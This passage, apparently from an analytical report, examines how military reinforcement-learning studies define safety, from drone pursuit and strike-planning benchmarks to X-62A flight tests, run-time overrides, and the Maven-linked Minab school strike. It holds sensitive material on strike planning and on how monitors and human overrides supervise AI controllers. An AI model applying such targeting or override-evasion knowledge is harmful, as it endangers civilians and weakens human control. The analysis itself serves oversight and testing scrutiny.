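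A second safeguard works more like the American filters. Before each step, the system replaces the drone's chosen acceleration with the nearest one that keeps enough distance from obstacles and from the other pursuer. But it checks only a tenth of a second ahead. A drone flying at the top speed of 40 metres per second needs 53 metres to stop, even at the maximum acceleration of 15 metres per second squared. With a 30-metre margin, the system would still first intervene only about 34 metres from a wall, when the drone has already left the safe set and can't brake in time.

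The finished system had a violation rate of 1.8 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent for a version without the upper layer that weighs risk and switches tactics. In separate tests, raising the desired clearance from 20 to 40 metres cut the violation rate from 8.1 to 4.7 per cent and lengthened the average chase from 38.6 to 46 seconds. With ten drones on each side, the violation rate reached about 11 per cent. Nobody set a maximum acceptable rate, so none of these results counts as a failure. The designers can show the trade-off between safety and speed, but a buyer would have to decide what violation rate is acceptable.

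The statistics are better than in most of this literature, with ten training runs for the main comparisons and 500 test flights for each version when comparing components. But the evaders followed the same policy in training and testing. They could switch between fleeing, hiding, feinting and fighting back, but they couldn't learn the pursuers' habits.

### Air combat without a safety limit

Other Chinese work on air combat uses no separate safety signal. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat*, trained a simulated F-16, an American fighter whose flight data are public, to win one-on-one fights at close range. One network sets the target roll and pitch rates, and another moves the control surfaces to reach them. The first network gains 100 points when the aircraft shoots down the enemy and loses 100 when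 it is shot down or breaks the altitude limit.

This reward subtracts as many points for a loss as it adds for a win. Suppose a bold policy wins 70 per cent of its fights and loses the rest, while a cautious one wins 30 per cent and never loses. The bold policy averages 40 points and the cautious one 30, so training favours the bold one. If a constraint capped losses at 5 per cent, only the cautious policy would qualify. Commanders might accept the bold policy for cheap uncrewed aircraft and reject it for crewed ones, but the reward does not reflect that choice.

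The aircraft's stability is also only one term in the flight-control network's reward. The network earns a point for each step on which the aircraft neither crashes nor goes out of control, and loses points for deviating from the commanded angles. When Chai and colleagues gave more weight to following commands, the network followed them better but kept the aircraft stable less reliably.

The fighter learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. The third generation beat the first in 78 per cent of 64 fights and the second in 84 per cent. Chai and colleagues don't present this as safe reinforcement learning. Their fighter had no safety constraint, and neither did FFI's wingman in Norway.

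Most of the team works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but one author works at the Shenyang Aircraft Design and Research Institute, which designs fighters for the Chinese military. The study is a borderline case of military research because its funding came from civilian national science programmes.

### Planning an air strike

The Turkish air strike study allows a fairer comparison of methods because it tested them all on the same missions. Bagci and colleagues built it on Command: Modern Operations, a commercial wargame. The policy makes only one decision, before take-off. It chooses when to attack the air defences, a corridor for each of two groups of aircraft, the weapons, whether to send decoys, and how far the defences must be weakened for the strike to go ahead. These choices give 8,640 possible plans, many of which amount to not carrying out the strike.

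The five scenarios include an air base with hardened shelters, a coastal command bunker and an underground ammunition store. Bagci and colleagues trained seven methods three times each, with 8,000 simulated missions per training run. They tested every policy on 200 new layouts of each scenario, which gives 15 combinations of scenario and training run per method. For each policy, they tested both its highest-ranked plan and plans drawn at random according to its probabilities. The randomly drawn plans matter because a planning tool would probably offer its users several options.

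| Method | How it treats the limits | Mean reward | Violations, best plan | Violations, drawn plans | Combinations within 5% (best, drawn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores them | 0.69 | 44.2% | 42.9% | 4, 2 |
| PPO-Lag | Adjustable price | 0.58 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 15, 10 |
| PPO-Lag+M | Adjustable price, with routes through closed airspace ruled out | 0.57 | 6.8% | 7.9% | 13, 11 |
| CPO | Average limit at each update | 0.50 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 13, 10 |
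| FOCOPS | Average limit, with a simpler update | 0.50 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 15, 14 |
| ASCPO | Upper bound on the cost | 0.35 | 0.8% | 18.0% | 14, 3 |
| HardNet-PPO | List of permitted plans | 0.57 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15, 15 |

Three quarters of the unconstrained policy's violations were flights into closed airspace, which its reward did not take into account. Most of the others were lost aircraft. In one scenario, the closed airspace lay beyond a border 75 kilometres to the left of the direct route. Crossing the border raised the reward by about 0.035, roughly 5 per cent, and the unconstrained policy crossed it in all 600 test missions.

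Constraints on the average sometimes failed as the theory predicts. One policy trained with CPO broke a limit in 3.4 per cent of its test missions, within the 5 per cent allowed, but all the violations happened in the air base scenario, where the rate was 17 per cent. Another CPO run stayed within 5 per cent in every scenario, so a buyer who knew only the training method couldn't have known whether a policy would do the same.

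HardNet-PPO, the team's own method, was the only one that stayed within the 5 per cent limit in every combination for both kinds of plan. For the best plan alone, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS did just as well. In 27 of its 30 tests, HardNet-PPO had few enough violations to show with 95 per cent confidence that it met the limit. These results come from three training runs, and the tests used the same five scenarios as the training. Most policies barely reacted to the layout. In 72 of 105 tests, the policy chose the same plan for all 200 missions.

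HardNet-PPO also limits violations during training. In each scenario, it can try a plan that is not on the permitted list only while fewer than 5 per cent of missions so far have had a violation, so each violation stops such experiments for about 20 missions. Over a full training run, HardNet-PPO broke a limit in about 4 per cent of missions, compared with 35 to 54 per cent for the unconstrained method.

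Two scenarios contained a plan that destroyed the targets without violations, but because of that restraint the constrained methods seldom found it. Excluding ASCPO, which learned almost nothing, they found such a plan in 3 of 30 attempts and stayed at home in 23. The unconstrained method found one in 3 of 6 attempts, after a period in which about two thirds of its simulated missions in that scenario went wrong.

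One of these plans was to release glide bombs from a low-level route on the far left, without attacking the air defences first. It produced no violations in 200 missions. Another policy flew the same route at high altitude, with a simultaneous attack on the defences, and lost at least one aircraft in 192 of 200 missions. HardNet-PPO found the safe plan in one training run. In the other two runs, it launched about 60 exploratory missions in this scenario, nearly all of which ended in a violation, and it learned not to launch.

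Limiting violations during training makes sense when the learner controls real machines. In a simulated wargame, no real aircraft are lost, so a team could let the policy fail freely at first and enforce the limits only at the end. Bagci and colleagues suggest instead that the learner deliberately investigate plans whose risk is uncertain.

A low violation rate doesn't prove that a plan is effective, either. In the coastal scenario, one HardNet-PPO policy launched the strike 200 times, violated no limits and destroyed nothing. Its reward was 0.349, compared with 0.346 for not launching at all.

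Three authors are at Istanbul Technical University and one is at Stanford. The study has a military subject, but they name no funder, so military funding is unconfirmed.

### Ten papers, one kind of safety?

An American study of hypersonic flight is a useful comparison because its vehicle faces tight physical limits and no enemy. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) builds a shield, or list of permitted actions, by dividing the possible states of a simulated vehicle into about 10,000 cells. A program deletes every cell from which no available action both respects the limits and leads to a remaining cell. Each deletion may leave other cells without such an action, so the program repeats the check until no more cells need deleting.

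The guarantee covers these cells but does not fully cover the vehicle, because the program tests each cell at a single point and the vehicle can be anywhere inside it. Rastgoftar also uses "safe" for a wider comfort zone of altitude, speed and angle, which the vehicle may leave without breaking a hard limit. Rastgoftar works at the University of Arizona and names no funder.

The table below covers ten studies discussed here, from four countries, whose rewards or limits are clear enough to compare. They weren't chosen through a systematic search, so the table can't show how common any approach is. Only five have a clear military connection: the one from the Chinese air force academy, the Norwegian one and the three from the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

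| Study | What the limit or reward protects | Type of limit | Threshold | Civilians, misidentified targets or escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, China | Own drones, from detection | Average total cost | 3 steps in radar range | None; coming close enough counts as identifying the target |
| Zhao and colleagues, China | Own drone, from obstacles | Check on each plan | A margin around each obstacle | None |
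| Li and colleagues, China | Own drones, from obstacles and each other | Part of the reward, plus a filter | 30 metres desired; no ceiling on violations | None |
| Chai and colleagues, China | Own aircraft | Part of the reward | No separate limit | None |
| Bagci and colleagues, Türkiye | Crewed aircraft, fuel reserves and closed airspace | Violation rate in each scenario | 5% of missions | Closed airspace beyond a border in one scenario |
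| Strand and colleagues, Norway | Nothing; the reward is for holding formation | No limit | None | None |
| Rastgoftar, United States | Own vehicle | Limit at every step | Mach 4 to 15; caps on pressure, load and heating | None |
| Hamilton and colleagues, United States | Both docking spacecraft | Limit at every step | Speed limit that tightens with distance | None |
| McQuinn and colleagues, United States | Own satellite | Limits at every moment | For example, sensor at least 40° from the Sun | None |
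| Dunlap and colleagues, United States | Inspecting and inspected spacecraft | Limits at every moment | 15 metres from the inspected craft, 10 metres between inspectors | None |

None of the ten studies has a signal for an "unintended engagement", the harm that Directive 3000.09 is meant to prevent. In the combat studies, the simulation identifies every target correctly. Bagci and colleagues allow for error about where the air defences are, and in one scenario the planner may misplace a missile site by tens of kilometres, but the target's identity is always correct. The closest thing to escalation in the table is crossing the border in their study, which counts as a violation only because someone marked the airspace beyond it as closed. Armed forces may handle unintended engagements and escalation elsewhere, through legal review or the people who choose the targets. In that case, a low violation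 rate is no evidence that a system handles them well.

The Chinese and American papers define safety in mostly the same way, mainly as keeping one's own machines intact. They also share mathematical methods. Yue and colleagues cite a 2019 OpenAI benchmark for their version of the constraint, and SAGE-LLM adapts the control barrier functions that the American laboratory uses in its satellite filters. The Chinese papers include both limits on averages and limits at every step, so there is no clear national preference for either.

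The clearest difference is that Yue and colleagues count being seen by an enemy as unsafe, whereas the American papers count collisions, overheating and empty batteries. Given the double meaning of *anquan*, a Chinese author might find it natural to treat detection as a safety matter. The mission is a simpler explanation, because a drone attacking an air defence site has to avoid radar and a satellite inspecting a passive object does not. Telling the two explanations apart would require papers from both countries on the same task, such as a Chinese study of spacecraft docking or an American one on evading air defences. The claim that the two militaries mean the same thing by "safe" is plausible but largely untested, because the table has only one confirmed Chinese military paper.

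## Tests on real aircraft

Most of these simulations give the program the exact position of every obstacle and every other aircraft. On a real aircraft, the program has to estimate these positions from cameras, satellite signals and radio messages, any of which can be wrong. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme started with this problem, and its first aircraft experiments took place on the ground.

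### Following a painted line

Boeing built TaxiNet, a neural network that helps a taxiing aircraft stay on the centreline of a runway. The network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle. A hand-written controller turns these two numbers into steering. TaxiNet learned from labelled images, according to *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), so it is not an example of reinforcement learning. It is still relevant because any learned policy on a real aircraft depends on estimates of this kind, and because the programme later put a similar monitor around a reinforcement learning policy.

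Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the line. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested an early version in a flight simulator, at random times of day and in random weather. Each run started the aircraft up to 8 metres from the line and up to 30 degrees off course. The aircraft had ten seconds to get within the limit and had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It did so in only 55 per cent of more than 4,000 runs.

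The university researchers on the team did not know which images Boeing had used to train the network, so they had to find its weak spots themselves. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. The aircraft also veered off course about 1,450 metres along the runway, where a second runway crosses and interrupts the markings. A less obvious cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which moved across the image on clear afternoons and caused errors in the network's estimates. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared. They also reran failed cases with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the steering controller was not at fault.

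Retraining on more varied images helped a great deal:

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

The last version still failed at the crossing, so the team went on to build a training set with extra images from that stretch.

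Much less is public about the live tests. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes an exercise in which a small test aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and steered around it. When the camera image became noisy or obscured, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. DARPA does not give the number of runs or mention any failures, so the failure rates above come entirely from simulation.

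Collins Aerospace, another contractor, designed a monitor for the same taxiing system. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three separate estimates of the distance to the centreline, based on GPS, conventional line detection in camera images, and motion sensors. The monitor uses the best available estimate and commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids needless stops on a runway.

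To test the monitor, the Collins team used badly trained networks. One had seen only morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another had seen only afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitor intervened with both networks. Cofer doesn't say how many runs there were, and asks whether engineers can always build a monitor that is easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, as long as GPS works, but with good GPS the aircraft hardly needs a camera to find the centreline. Without GPS, the monitor has to rely on line detection, which can also fail when markings are missing, or on motion sensors, whose errors grow with time.

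### A detour that can be checked in advance

The programme's second aircraft problem did use reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained a policy to steer a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, around another aircraft and back to its route. Training took 100 million steps, or about three years of simulated flying, in a simple two-dimensional world. They limited the simulated aircraft to turning at 3 degrees per second, below the real Caravan's 5, so that the real aircraft could always fly the course the policy chose.

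Connecting the policy directly to the vehicle's controls was unreliable and caused oscillations. The team instead ran the policy forward in the simple simulation and turned its path into 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, for the existing autopilot. This takes less than 60 milliseconds and produces a plan for nearly seven minutes of flight. A person or another program can check the whole plan before the aircraft starts following it.

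In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the policy avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98 per cent of the time. Most failures began with the two aircraft so close that probably no monitor could have prevented a conflict. Osipychev and colleagues considered the failure rate too high to use the policy without a separate safety layer. They assumed that the other aircraft kept to its course and that its position was known exactly.

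The live demonstration took place in 2021 at an airport in Washington State. According to Cofer (2023) in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a second aircraft played the intruder and broadcast its position by radio. The neural network and a backup planner each proposed a detour, and a run time assurance component predicted the paths of both aircraft and chose between the detours. The demonstration cases included various angles of approach, a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. Cofer doesn't say which cases used real aircraft or how many encounters the aircraft flew, and Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data to a separate paper.

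Cofer also reports a mathematical check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which used a program that can search whole ranges of inputs for a bad response. When the two aircraft flew in the same direction and were dangerously close, the network always turned its aircraft away. But the check found cases where an intruder was approaching at the minimum permitted distance and the network did not turn its aircraft away. That situation had probably seldom come up in training, and a short series of flights could easily miss it too.

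### Dogfights in the X-62A

In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, learned agents flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 also known as VISTA, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The first flights took place over several days in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that the X-62A flew against various simulated adversaries, which are much cheaper and safer than real ones. By September 2023 the agents were flying against a real F-16 with a human pilot, a test that DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first of its kind in the air.

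DefenseScoop (2024) reported 21 test flights between those two dates. The Air Force's own account is Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The team increased the danger gradually, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then attacks, and finally nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

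Air Force pilots who practise dogfighting follow training rules meant to prevent accidents, such as a minimum distance between aircraft and a minimum altitude. The agents had to follow such rules too, and Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that they followed all of them. Kohler makes a different claim, that the safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to use the switch that disengages the AI during the dogfights. An agent could briefly break a distance rule without the pilot taking over, and a careful pilot might take over before the agent broke any rule. Kohler's claim also doesn't cover the other flights.

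The test conditions favoured the agents in some ways. Search, the Air Force test pilot, notes that VISTA has no real-world sensors and that its tests included neither contested environments nor uncooperative adversaries. The flights are therefore good evidence that a learned policy can control a real fighter through violent manoeuvres, but weaker evidence of how it behaves when its estimate of the enemy's position is wrong.

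### An automatic override in the same jet

In September 2024, another team used the X-62A to test an automatic override called Guardrails. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights with 14 test points, paid for by the Air Force's research office. As far as the team knows, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Guardrails can supervise a person or an AI agent, but in these flights it supervised a human test pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits it enforced.

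Guardrails constantly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the smallest safety margin $h$ along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h)}.$$

The constant $\beta$ determines how early the backup begins to take over. When $\beta h$ is 3, the backup supplies 5 per cent of the command. At 0.7 it supplies about half, and when the margin $h$ is zero it has full control. The pilot therefore feels a gradual push instead of a sudden switch.

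The jet stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and did not cross an imaginary boundary even when the pilot repeatedly banked towards it. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. But the jet exceeded the limit of 4 g, four times the force of gravity, by a fraction of a g. Guardrails capped the command at 4 g, and the aircraft's response was more complicated than the simple delay in the model. These were violations under the strict definition, which requires a limit to hold at every moment, but they were small, and a margin on the command could have prevented them.

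Other problems were outside the stated limits. When the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the jet bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between pilot and backup. In some tests it also lost speed rapidly. Speed was not one of the limits, and the model did not include changes in speed, so Guardrails was not set up to prevent this. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and on its angle to the airflow. A person in the cockpit could notice the falling speed without being told to watch for it, which is a good reason to have one there during early tests.

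The guarantee strictly applies only to the simplified model, which treats the jet as a point and ignores wind. Singletary and colleagues cite work on drones and walking robots in which filters built on simple models still worked on the full machine. Their own flights support this for altitude and boundary limits.

An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), put a similar override above a network trained by reinforcement learning. In simulation, the network flew a detailed model of the X-62A built from flight data, and the override kept it within its limits after some tuning. In the dogfights, a learned agent flew a real jet with a human as backup, while the Guardrails flights tested an automatic backup with a human flying. An uncrewed fighter would need the learned agent and the automatic backup to work together in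 the air.

### F-16s from the ordinary fleet

There is only one X-62A, which limits how much testing can be done with it. The Air Force and DARPA have converted several standard F-16s under the VENOM programme. The AI-controlled flights that DARPA announced in July 2026 took place at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The conversion kit connects to the flight controls and mission systems, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. According to the programme manager, James Valpiani, the team automated the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software.

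The F-16s now serve the AIR programme, which plans to test several agents at once. Beyond visual range, agents must decide when to use radar and fire missiles, usually with incomplete information. Search writes that AIR will also study what happens when conditions drift from those in training. These conditions are much closer to those the X-62A tests left out. Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how trustworthy combat AI is in the confusion of war. The announcement doesn't give the number of flights or mention whether a pilot had to take over.

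### Aircraft without a pilot

Uncrewed jets are already flying with autonomy software. Aviation News' *Collins Aerospace Successfully Tests Sidekick Autonomy Software on YFQ-42A Jet* (2026) describes a four-hour flight in February by an aircraft built for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. Chomsky's *Collins Aerospace tests Sidekick autonomy software in YFQ-42A flight* attributes the claim of success to the company. "Mission autonomy" can mean hand-written rules, so this flight isn't necessarily evidence about learned policies. The Air Force Research Laboratory's flight of the XQ-58A is more relevant, because AI agents flew that aircraft.

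In March 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that Huang Juntao's team at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center in Sichuan had flown a small drone controlled by an AI agent against a similar drone that a person flew from the ground. The AI drone won in about 90 seconds. Small drones are cheap to replace and carry no crew, so a team can try manoeuvres that would be too dangerous in a crewed aircraft. But a person on the ground has a poorer view than a pilot in a cockpit, and winning a fight doesn't show that the agent can stay within a safety limit.

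### What protected the crewed tests

The most obvious protection in the American jets was a safety pilot who could take control with a switch, but this was a weaker safeguard at close range. If the dogfighting aircraft approached each other at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet between them in about 1.1 seconds. The pilot had to recognise a dangerous approach well before that point. As Miller and colleagues showed for automatic switches, even a perfect backup can't help if it gets control too late.

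In an uncrewed aircraft, the switch moves to the ground or to another cockpit. It depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam. The person at the switch sees only what the link transmits and may be responsible for several aircraft. Designers also have to decide what the aircraft does when the link fails. It could fly home, circle, or continue its mission, and each could be dangerous in some situations.

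The second protection was a controlled setting. In a 2022 hazard analysis, Hobbs and colleagues set out the conditions for a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft back into formation. A human pilot would fly the aircraft into the test range before the network took over, and out again afterwards. All flights would take place in daylight, and the team would plan and simulate every scenario first. Separate flights would test the override with a scripted controller. An uncrewed aircraft can have all these conditions during testing but almost none of them in combat. It could still enforce a boundary around its area of operations, but nobody could guarantee that the area contained only participants.

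An uncrewed aircraft can keep its proven flight-control software when a learned agent is added. In the X-62A and the VENOM jets, the agent selected the manoeuvres, while conventional software below it moved the control surfaces. Engineers can test that lower layer with the usual methods and replace the agent without rewriting it. Collins integrated its software with the YFQ-42A through a government standard for connecting mission software to different aircraft. The standard encourages the same separation between layers. The lower layer can prevent a manoeuvre that would break the wings, but it can't detect that the agent is pursuing the wrong target, such as an airliner.

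The crewed tests also had a cooperative opponent. The pilot of the other F-16 was trying to win the exercise but also wanted both aircraft to land safely, and could break off if the agent did something strange. Enemy pilots have no reason to keep the agent's aircraft safe, and may look for manoeuvres that push it towards the ground or out of its assigned area.

### What 21 flights can show

Twenty-one flights without a failure would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 13 per cent per flight. Showing that the rate is below one in ten would take 29 flights without a failure. Both figures assume that the same system flew every time in similar conditions. The Air Combat Evolution team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight, so the version that fought the human pilot in September 2023 had a much shorter flight record than the programme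 as a whole.

TaxiNet shows how easily a short series of tests can miss a fault. The best retrained version left the runway in 0.6 per cent of simulated runs, so it would have had an 88 per cent chance of staying on the runway throughout 21 random runs. Tests run only in the late morning, when even the original version performed well, would probably have missed its trouble with shadows. Flight testers have good reasons to choose favourable conditions when people are aboard, but as a result the most dangerous situations get the least testing.

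Flights are much better at revealing differences between the simulator and the real aircraft that appear on nearly every flight. Five flights were enough to show that the X-62A overshot its g limit and bobbed near the altitude floor. Engineers can correct the simulator for differences like these and then run the thousands of trials needed to look for rarer failures. This approach is promising for collisions with the ground or another aircraft, because the physics is well understood. It is much less promising for an enemy's tactics, because a few flights against cooperative pilots give engineers little information for correcting the simulated enemy.

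## What the record of systems in use shows

The best documented failure of military AI in recent combat involved decision-support software, which helps people decide what to attack, rather than a controller trained by reinforcement learning. There is no well-documented public case of a learned policy steering a weapon to the wrong target, probably because few such policies have been used in combat. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes AI's role in American operations as growing but doubts that it will soon transform physical autonomous systems.

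### Maven in the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, merges intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. American planners used it when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the early pace at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

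Accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven did. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank targets. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest. Either way, military doctrine requires people to positively identify each target, weigh the expected collateral damage and get a legal review before a commander approves a strike. The protection these checks give depends on how much time people have to do them.

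### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the Iran war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media report 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US databases still listed it as a Guard facility. In *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) draws largely on Bloomberg's reporting to explain why the error went uncorrected. Satellite images had shown a separating wall, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings years before the attack. Some analysts noticed, but their observations never reached the main database that planners used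 for targeting. The school also had a public website, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents.

Three sources told CNN that before the deadly Minab school strike, for the sake of "expediency", people had ignored repeated prompts to re-verify old intelligence, although the target-development software displayed alerts. The New Arab relays their account in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

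How much AI contributed is less clear. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation listed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the causes, according to Chennamkulath, and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gives a similar account. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the Pentagon's testing but think the evidence points to stale intelligence and disconnected databases, not a discrete AI error. Both accounts can be true, because software can work as designed on a false record, and the speed it makes possible can leave people less time to notice that the record is false.

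The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. Much of what is public about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, who may have reasons to blame the software, the analysts or the commanders.

The same kind of error has happened without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The director of the CIA, George Tenet, told Congress that his agency had mislocated a Yugoslav arms agency and that the military's databases still placed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubted the target beforehand, but the doubts did not stop the strike. (China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.)

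### Would a safety limit have stopped it?

The limits in the simulations and flight tests mostly concern how the machine itself moves. Nothing public suggests that the missile at Minab strayed from its aim point, so a limit on altitude, speed or distance from friendly aircraft would have made no difference. The Turkish air strike planner would have recorded the strike as a destroyed target with no violation.

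A designer could add a limit that protects civilians. Suppose a filter blocks any aim point $x$ within 200 metres of a protected site. In the form of a barrier function, the requirement is

$$h(x) = \min_j \lVert x - p_j \rVert - 200 \ge 0,$$

where $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the positions of the protected sites on a list. If the list omits the school and the nearest site on it is a hospital three kilometres away, $h$ is 2,800 and the filter approves the strike. The calculation is correct, and the result is the same as when a vehicle's sensor misses a wall.

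A limit on the rate of violations allows more violations as the number of strikes grows. The 5 per cent limit in the Turkish study would permit 50 bad strikes among the first 1,000 and 650 among 13,000. Someone would also have to find out which strikes were bad to check whether the limit had been met.

A limit on the age of the evidence would have been more likely to work. The software could withhold any target until someone had checked it against recent imagery, which would apply DARPA's idea of continual assurance to targets. Run time assurance combines a monitor with the authority to intervene. If CNN's sources are right, the targeting software already had the monitor but lacked the authority to withhold the target.

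If each recheck took an analyst half an hour, such a rule would require 500 hours for 1,000 targets, or about 63 analysts working one eight-hour shift. That seems feasible for a campaign of this size, particularly since planners can check buildings before a war begins. But the recheck would have to use independent evidence, because an analyst who consulted the same database would have found the same false entry. Collins Aerospace applied the same principle of independence when it designed its taxiing monitor.

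### Weapons that act with less human involvement

The Patriot air defence system is an older case that is closer to autonomous control. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members. As Kane and Chaudhry recount, the system ran mostly on automatic, and a Defense Science Board task force found that its operators could not challenge the sensor readings once the system's assumptions failed. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, using overly broad criteria, and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

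The Patriot used engineered rules, not a learned policy, and decades of testing had not prevented the failure. The case is still good evidence about supervision, because the operators formally had a choice but had been trained to trust the system and had little independent information. Directive 3000.09 now exempts many supervised defensive systems of this kind from its senior review, but not from testing.

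There is much less evidence about autonomous drones. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that can attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish whether the drones chose their own targets in those attacks or whether they killed anyone. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the danger exposed at Minab is familiar in semi-autonomous warfare. This testimony is informed but doesn't document a particular failure.

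The better documented drone failures concern reliability. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Altius attack drones, made by the American company Anduril, because they crashed and missed their targets. It also reported that more than a dozen uncrewed boats failed during a US Navy exercise and were left idle in the water. Anduril described such problems as a normal part of weapons development. Neither report shows that a policy trained by reinforcement learning was responsible. The boat failures do show that stopping is not always the safe response, since a stationary boat can be a hazard to nearby vessels.

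Strikes on the wrong target are harder to document than crashes. An attack drone usually destroys itself and its data, the front line is dangerous to investigate, and both armies have reasons to conceal mistakes. The lack of public cases from Ukraine is therefore weak evidence that autonomous drones there seldom hit the wrong target.

### One known error among 13,000 strikes

Maven's error rate can't be calculated by dividing one school by 13,000 strikes, because nobody has published an independent examination of every strike. If such an examination had found a single error, the true rate would be below about 4 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The Minab strike became known because the victims were children and the building was easy to recognise in photographs, but a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse might never be reported.

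The most recent public accuracy figures date from 2024. Kane and Chaudhry report that in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures measure object recognition, not how often strikes hit the right target. AI has progressed rapidly in the two years since, so the gap may have closed or reversed, but there is no public test of the version used in combat.

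Successes are just as hard to measure. Commanders and suppliers announce them, usually without saying how many attempts were made. A fair comparison would also need the error rate of human planners working without AI on similar targets at a similar pace.

### Testing against a 30-day target

Better testing could fill some of these gaps, but the Pentagon has been trying to get AI into service faster. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued a strategy for accelerating military AI. Under the strategy, a primary criterion in future purchases will be whether suppliers can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026)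 lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that the department wants to eliminate.

The board's power could affect weapons as well as office software. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board's authority appears to cover the directive's testing rules. There is no public record of the board waiving them.

Thirty days may be long enough to test a language model. The 59 trials without a failure that would support a 5 per cent limit on the failure rate might take minutes, whereas 59 test flights could take months. But testers also need realistic cases with known answers, people cleared to see them, and a comparison with human analysts, and they need to repeat the work whenever the model changes.

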